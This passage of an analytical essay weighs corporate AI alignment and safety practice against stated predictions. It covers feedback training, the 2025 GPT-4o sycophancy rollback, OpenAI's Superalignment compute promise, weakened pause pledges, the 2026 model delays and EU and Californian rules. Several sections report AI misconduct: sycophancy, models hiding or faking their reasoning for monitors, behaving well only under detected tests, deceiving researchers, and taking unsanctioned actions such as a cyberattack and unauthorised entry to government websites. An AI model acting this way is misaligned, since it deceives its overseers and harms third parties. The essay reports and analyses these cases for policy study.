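Legal duties will outlast companies' voluntary teams. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in 2022, while its housing settlement ran until June 2026. The prediction would fail if governments repealed the main AI laws, or stopped enforcing them, while the voluntary teams carried on. One case already partly contradicts it. President Biden's 2023 executive order imposed reporting duties on AI developers, and his successor rescinded it in January 2025. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the voluntary pledges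 companies had made to the same White House stayed in place. The prediction is therefore more likely to hold for court orders and legislation than for rules that a new president can cancel.

Anyone making these predictions in late 2026 already knows how several of the test cases turned out, so matching those cases supports the predictions less than matching later events would.

### What is different about alignment

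Most earlier value work added a feature to a product or took one away, whereas alignment methods change the model itself. The best-known example is training on human feedback. People compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score responses. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores, so if A scores one point higher, about 73 per cent of people would choose it. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly.

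When OpenAI tried this on GPT-3 in 2022, people preferred the responses of a small model trained on feedback to those of the original model, which was more than 100 times larger. The feedback-trained models also made things up less often and, when asked to be respectful, produced less toxic text, though they showed no clear improvement on social bias. For the largest model, the extra training took under 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3 originally. ChatGPT used the same method later that year. Even a company with no interest in ethics would have adopted it. This is good evidence for the first prediction and a reason to expect alignment to do better than privacy, where the protective choice often means giving up data the company could sell.

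Training on feedback also makes a value easier to lose by accident. A privacy warning in a running app stays until somebody deletes it, but a model's habits depend on all of its training, so a team can weaken one habit while trying to improve another. People may also reward a response because it flatters them.

Alignment staff tend to work closer to the product than earlier ethics staff did. Twitter's ethics team studied an algorithm that other people had built, whereas at OpenAI alignment is a stage of production. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for a model released that September, has a section on "Alignment Values Training". People who help set the training targets don't need to persuade another department to add a feature.

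Executives at these companies also say that they fear their own technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down because work on the risks could not keep up. His alignment staff do not have to convince him that the danger exists, unlike Axon's board, which had to make that case about the drone. But companies have kept building despite this fear. Fortune (2026) reported that Marks, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, said "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In his view, companies continue because of commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible competitors will win.

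Companies also have a selfish reason for caution. An AI agent that ignores its instructions may damage the company that made it, whereas an app that leaks a runner's address harms the runner. In 2026, models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing internally took unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

Other differences suggest worse results. Outsiders can check an app's privacy settings, but testing a model is less reliable because it may behave well only because it has detected the test. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that some of the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

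Withholding a release also protects people less than it used to. Axon's drone could not hurt anyone while it was unfinished, but an AI company can use an unreleased model internally. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic used an unreleased model "heavily" for coding and generating data. Anthropic described the model as one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to sell, so this isn't evidence that the company gave up a product for safety.

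### How a behaviour document enters training

A behaviour document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, affects a model only if developers turn it into training data or scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual process, which starts with a model already trained on a huge amount of text. The company trains this model on ideal responses written by people or other models. It then has the model answer many requests, scores the answers, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and consistent with the Model Spec. Following the document is therefore one goal among several, and the developers decide how much it counts.

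OpenAI has also trained models to reason about its safety rules, with a method it calls deliberative alignment. A model first receives a difficult request with the relevant rules, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. Another model, which can see the rules, keeps only the good examples. OpenAI then removes the rules from the requests and trains a new model on what is left, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. A final round of training rewards answers that follow the rules.

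Anthropic said in January 2026 that Claude uses the constitution to produce training data for later models, including conversations in which the constitution matters, responses that fit it, and rankings of possible responses.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct had not reached this stage when THE Journal described it in September 2026. The draft puts human control above capability and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The shutdown requirement would be simple to test later. Microsoft could train one version of a model with the code and one without it, give both the same long tasks, interrupt them, and publish how often each resisted.

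### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged this.

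Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small shift in the weight given to each signal can change which answer training favours. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 70 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.71 to 0.69. If it counts for 60 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training then pushes the model towards flattery.

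OpenAI's standard tests of the new version generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before its launch, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried more about tone and style, and did not specifically report sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet no test before launch measured it. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update.

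By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

The launch fits the prediction about delays well. The tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, so the testers could give an opinion but couldn't stop the launch. The rollback is weaker evidence of good values, because by then the flattery was also bad for the product. People liked it in a short trial, but it annoyed many of them within days. Nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if the flattering model had stayed popular. The Model Spec gave staff a standard for calling the launch a failure, but user complaints would probably have led to the same rollback without it. Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI's own account,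 which is unusually frank, though outsiders have not seen the testers' notes.

OpenAI promised afterwards to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the user numbers look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its review. GPT-6.1 Astra was a harder test of that promise 17 months later.

### The computing power promised to Superalignment

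In 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. The company publicly promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it then had. Less than a year later, about half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never kept the promise, and that its leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips.

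The promise was also vague. Quartz relays one person's complaint that OpenAI never settled whether the promise meant 20 per cent or 5 per cent a year for four years. According to the same accounts, the team's budget never came close to 20 per cent.

The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a line Fortune (2024) quoted when reporting further departures. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into wider research, according to a Bloomberg report that Goldman (2024) cites. In February 2026 it also dismantled a newer group, the mission alignment team, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026).

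The sources who say the promise was broken are anonymous and probably sympathised with the team. But there were several of them, and OpenAI could have answered them by publishing the share of computing power the team had used. No outsider could check that share while the team existed. The case therefore strongly supports the prediction that such promises erode, and this one did so in under a year.

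Closing the Superalignment team doesn't mean that OpenAI stopped doing alignment work. The GPT-6 Astra safety document has long sections on whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users or behaves differently when it detects a test. Some of that work may be what the Superalignment team wanted. To show whether closing the team mattered, OpenAI would need to publish how much computing power all its alignment projects used in the year before the closure and the year after.

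### Scores for keeping promises

Wang and colleagues examined a wider set of promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting their limitations and protecting their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and gave a company a point for each item that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done.

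The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero there.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that guards its weights well has good reason not to publish the details, and some of the 16 companies hardly develop models at all. Developers also have a commercial interest in protecting their weights, which are among their most valuable secrets, so the first prediction implies more protection than the scores suggest. A company with a high score may have earned it with work it was already doing. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to say what they changed because of the promise.

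Later safety frameworks are more detailed but still hard to hold companies to. In them, companies describe which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against standards adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that combined the best practice of all its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the median of about 18 per cent. They acknowledge that low scores are natural in a young field. A more serious finding is that the commitments were often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them.

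The clearest evidence of erosion is in promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to stop on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several members of its grading panel share its concerns. Those views may have affected the grades, the highest of which was Anthropic's C+, but anyone can check the changes to a pledge by comparing its old and new wording.

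Under its revised policy, Anthropic now expects to publish a report on catastrophic risks every three to six months. This is much weaker than a promise to pause, since the company can describe a danger fully and carry on, but outsiders can check whether each report appears.

### Models that companies held back

By the summer of 2026, then, the promises to pause had become weaker. Over the following months both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down anyway.

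OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). On 1 September it announced a broad release, with the strongest of these abilities limited at first to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April but kept it from the public, partly because it considered the model too dangerous, then released Fable 5, a model of the same class, in June (Fortune, 2026). These decisions gave the companies weeks or months to add safeguards but cost them some sales.

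GPT-6.1 Astra is the best counterexample to a gloomy reading. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October but held it back in late September after its own researchers raised concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against its unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises *The Wall Street Journal*'s account, in which the model had also tried to deceive researchers and OpenAI cancelled the launch outright.

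With GPT-4o, OpenAI had overruled its uneasy testers. This time the people with doubts prevailed, as the company had said it would allow. But it was also under much more pressure. It had recently disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and had paused the training of its most advanced models. AI executives were due at the White House the next day. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime, and it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for the next version, seven weeks later. An agent that lies and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product for a business, so safety and commercial interests may have favoured the same decision.

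Anthropic's largest delay came before it had a new model to sell. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data) for its next model. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Its main purposes were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the commitment on which companies had scored worst. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

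He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. The company now has public shareholders, who may dislike such delays.

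Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new models while it improved its misuse-detection software, and limited its own staff's use of another model during further tests. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei saying the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether this was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and need its chips for later stages of training anyway, in which case it gave up little by delaying. Outsiders can't rule this out. The best evidence would be a training schedule from before the decision, which some outsiders may be able to see. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to its employees'. If one of them confirmed that the start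 date had moved and that the chips had not gone to another capable model, the delay would become much stronger evidence.

Other critics accept that the delay is real but think it is far too short. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, which would be feasible for the United States only with China's agreement. Amodei thinks that a general pause is neither possible nor desirable. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but the company would make that judgement itself.

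More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that the companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many staff no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some think researchers will find a solution, while others want to stop training new models. They are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Several said they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

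OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it may slow down or hold back even when this is costly. Both replies are consistent with what the companies did that autumn, but neither includes a commitment that an outsider could check. The sources' accounts are good evidence of a serious dispute, but they are weak evidence of how many employees are on each side, because the sources were anonymous and not a random sample of staff.

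The delays of 2026 are consistent with the prediction that work that delays a release loses without a powerful ally, because executives themselves supported it. They do suggest that alignment staff have such allies more often than ethics staff did. A stronger counterexample would be a company that kept a profitable model off the market for a year while a competitor sold an equivalent. Competition makes that kind of restraint hard to sustain. When Anthropic refused the US Defense Department's terms in early 2026, the department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Anthropic kept to its position despite these consequences, but the department still got AI from a competitor.

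### Who can stop a launch?

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Makers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, an outside veto that ethics boards lacked. But the Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, so there is little record of how it will use them. The duties also apply mainly to models that companies offer in the EU, and it is less clear how far they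 cover a model that a company uses only in its own research.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents, normally within 15 days. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which matters if companies don't release their strongest models. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. It does not let the state block a launch, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about a millionth of Anthropic's value, which Fortune put at $965 billion in June.

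Under the Californian law, it can now be illegal for a company to break its own published framework. But the company still writes the framework and can revise it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. If the typical framework is as vague as Stelling and colleagues found, a company may be able to comply without doing much. That would be the same symbolic compliance that Waldman found in privacy offices. An early test will be whether California ever penalises a company for releasing a model that it should have held back under its own framework.

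The US government has already used export controls to block access to AI models. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department suspended foreigners' access to it and to Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the suspension the first known American use of export controls in this way.

The two sides disagree about the reason. Anthropic said the problem was a narrow way to bypass the model's safeguards, and that it had received no detailed written case. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Amodei had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. It also reported that the models were back by 1 July and that Anthropic had agreed to let federal authorities test future ones before release.

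Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes one person familiar with the events who called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". The episode shows that an outside veto can work quickly. It also shows that such a veto is weak without a published standard, since neither Anthropic nor the public could tell in advance what would trigger it, and a later administration may use it differently or not at all. Amodei has since suggested that Congress could let a federal centre decide when a pause in training is warranted.

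Final authority inside the companies is still concentrated at the top. At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the board, and the trust's members are not allowed to own company shares directly. But the seven co-founders, including Amodei, control just over half of the votes on most other matters. At Google DeepMind, the Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body can halt a release independently of the executives.

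OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews dangerous abilities, but the company's leaders can override its advice. Above those leaders, a safety committee on the board of the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI can order the company to halt a release. Delaware's attorney general accepted terms giving the committee this power when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The power is the closest thing at any of these companies to the veto that ethics staff have long asked for. OpenAI does not seem to have said whether the committee has ever used it.
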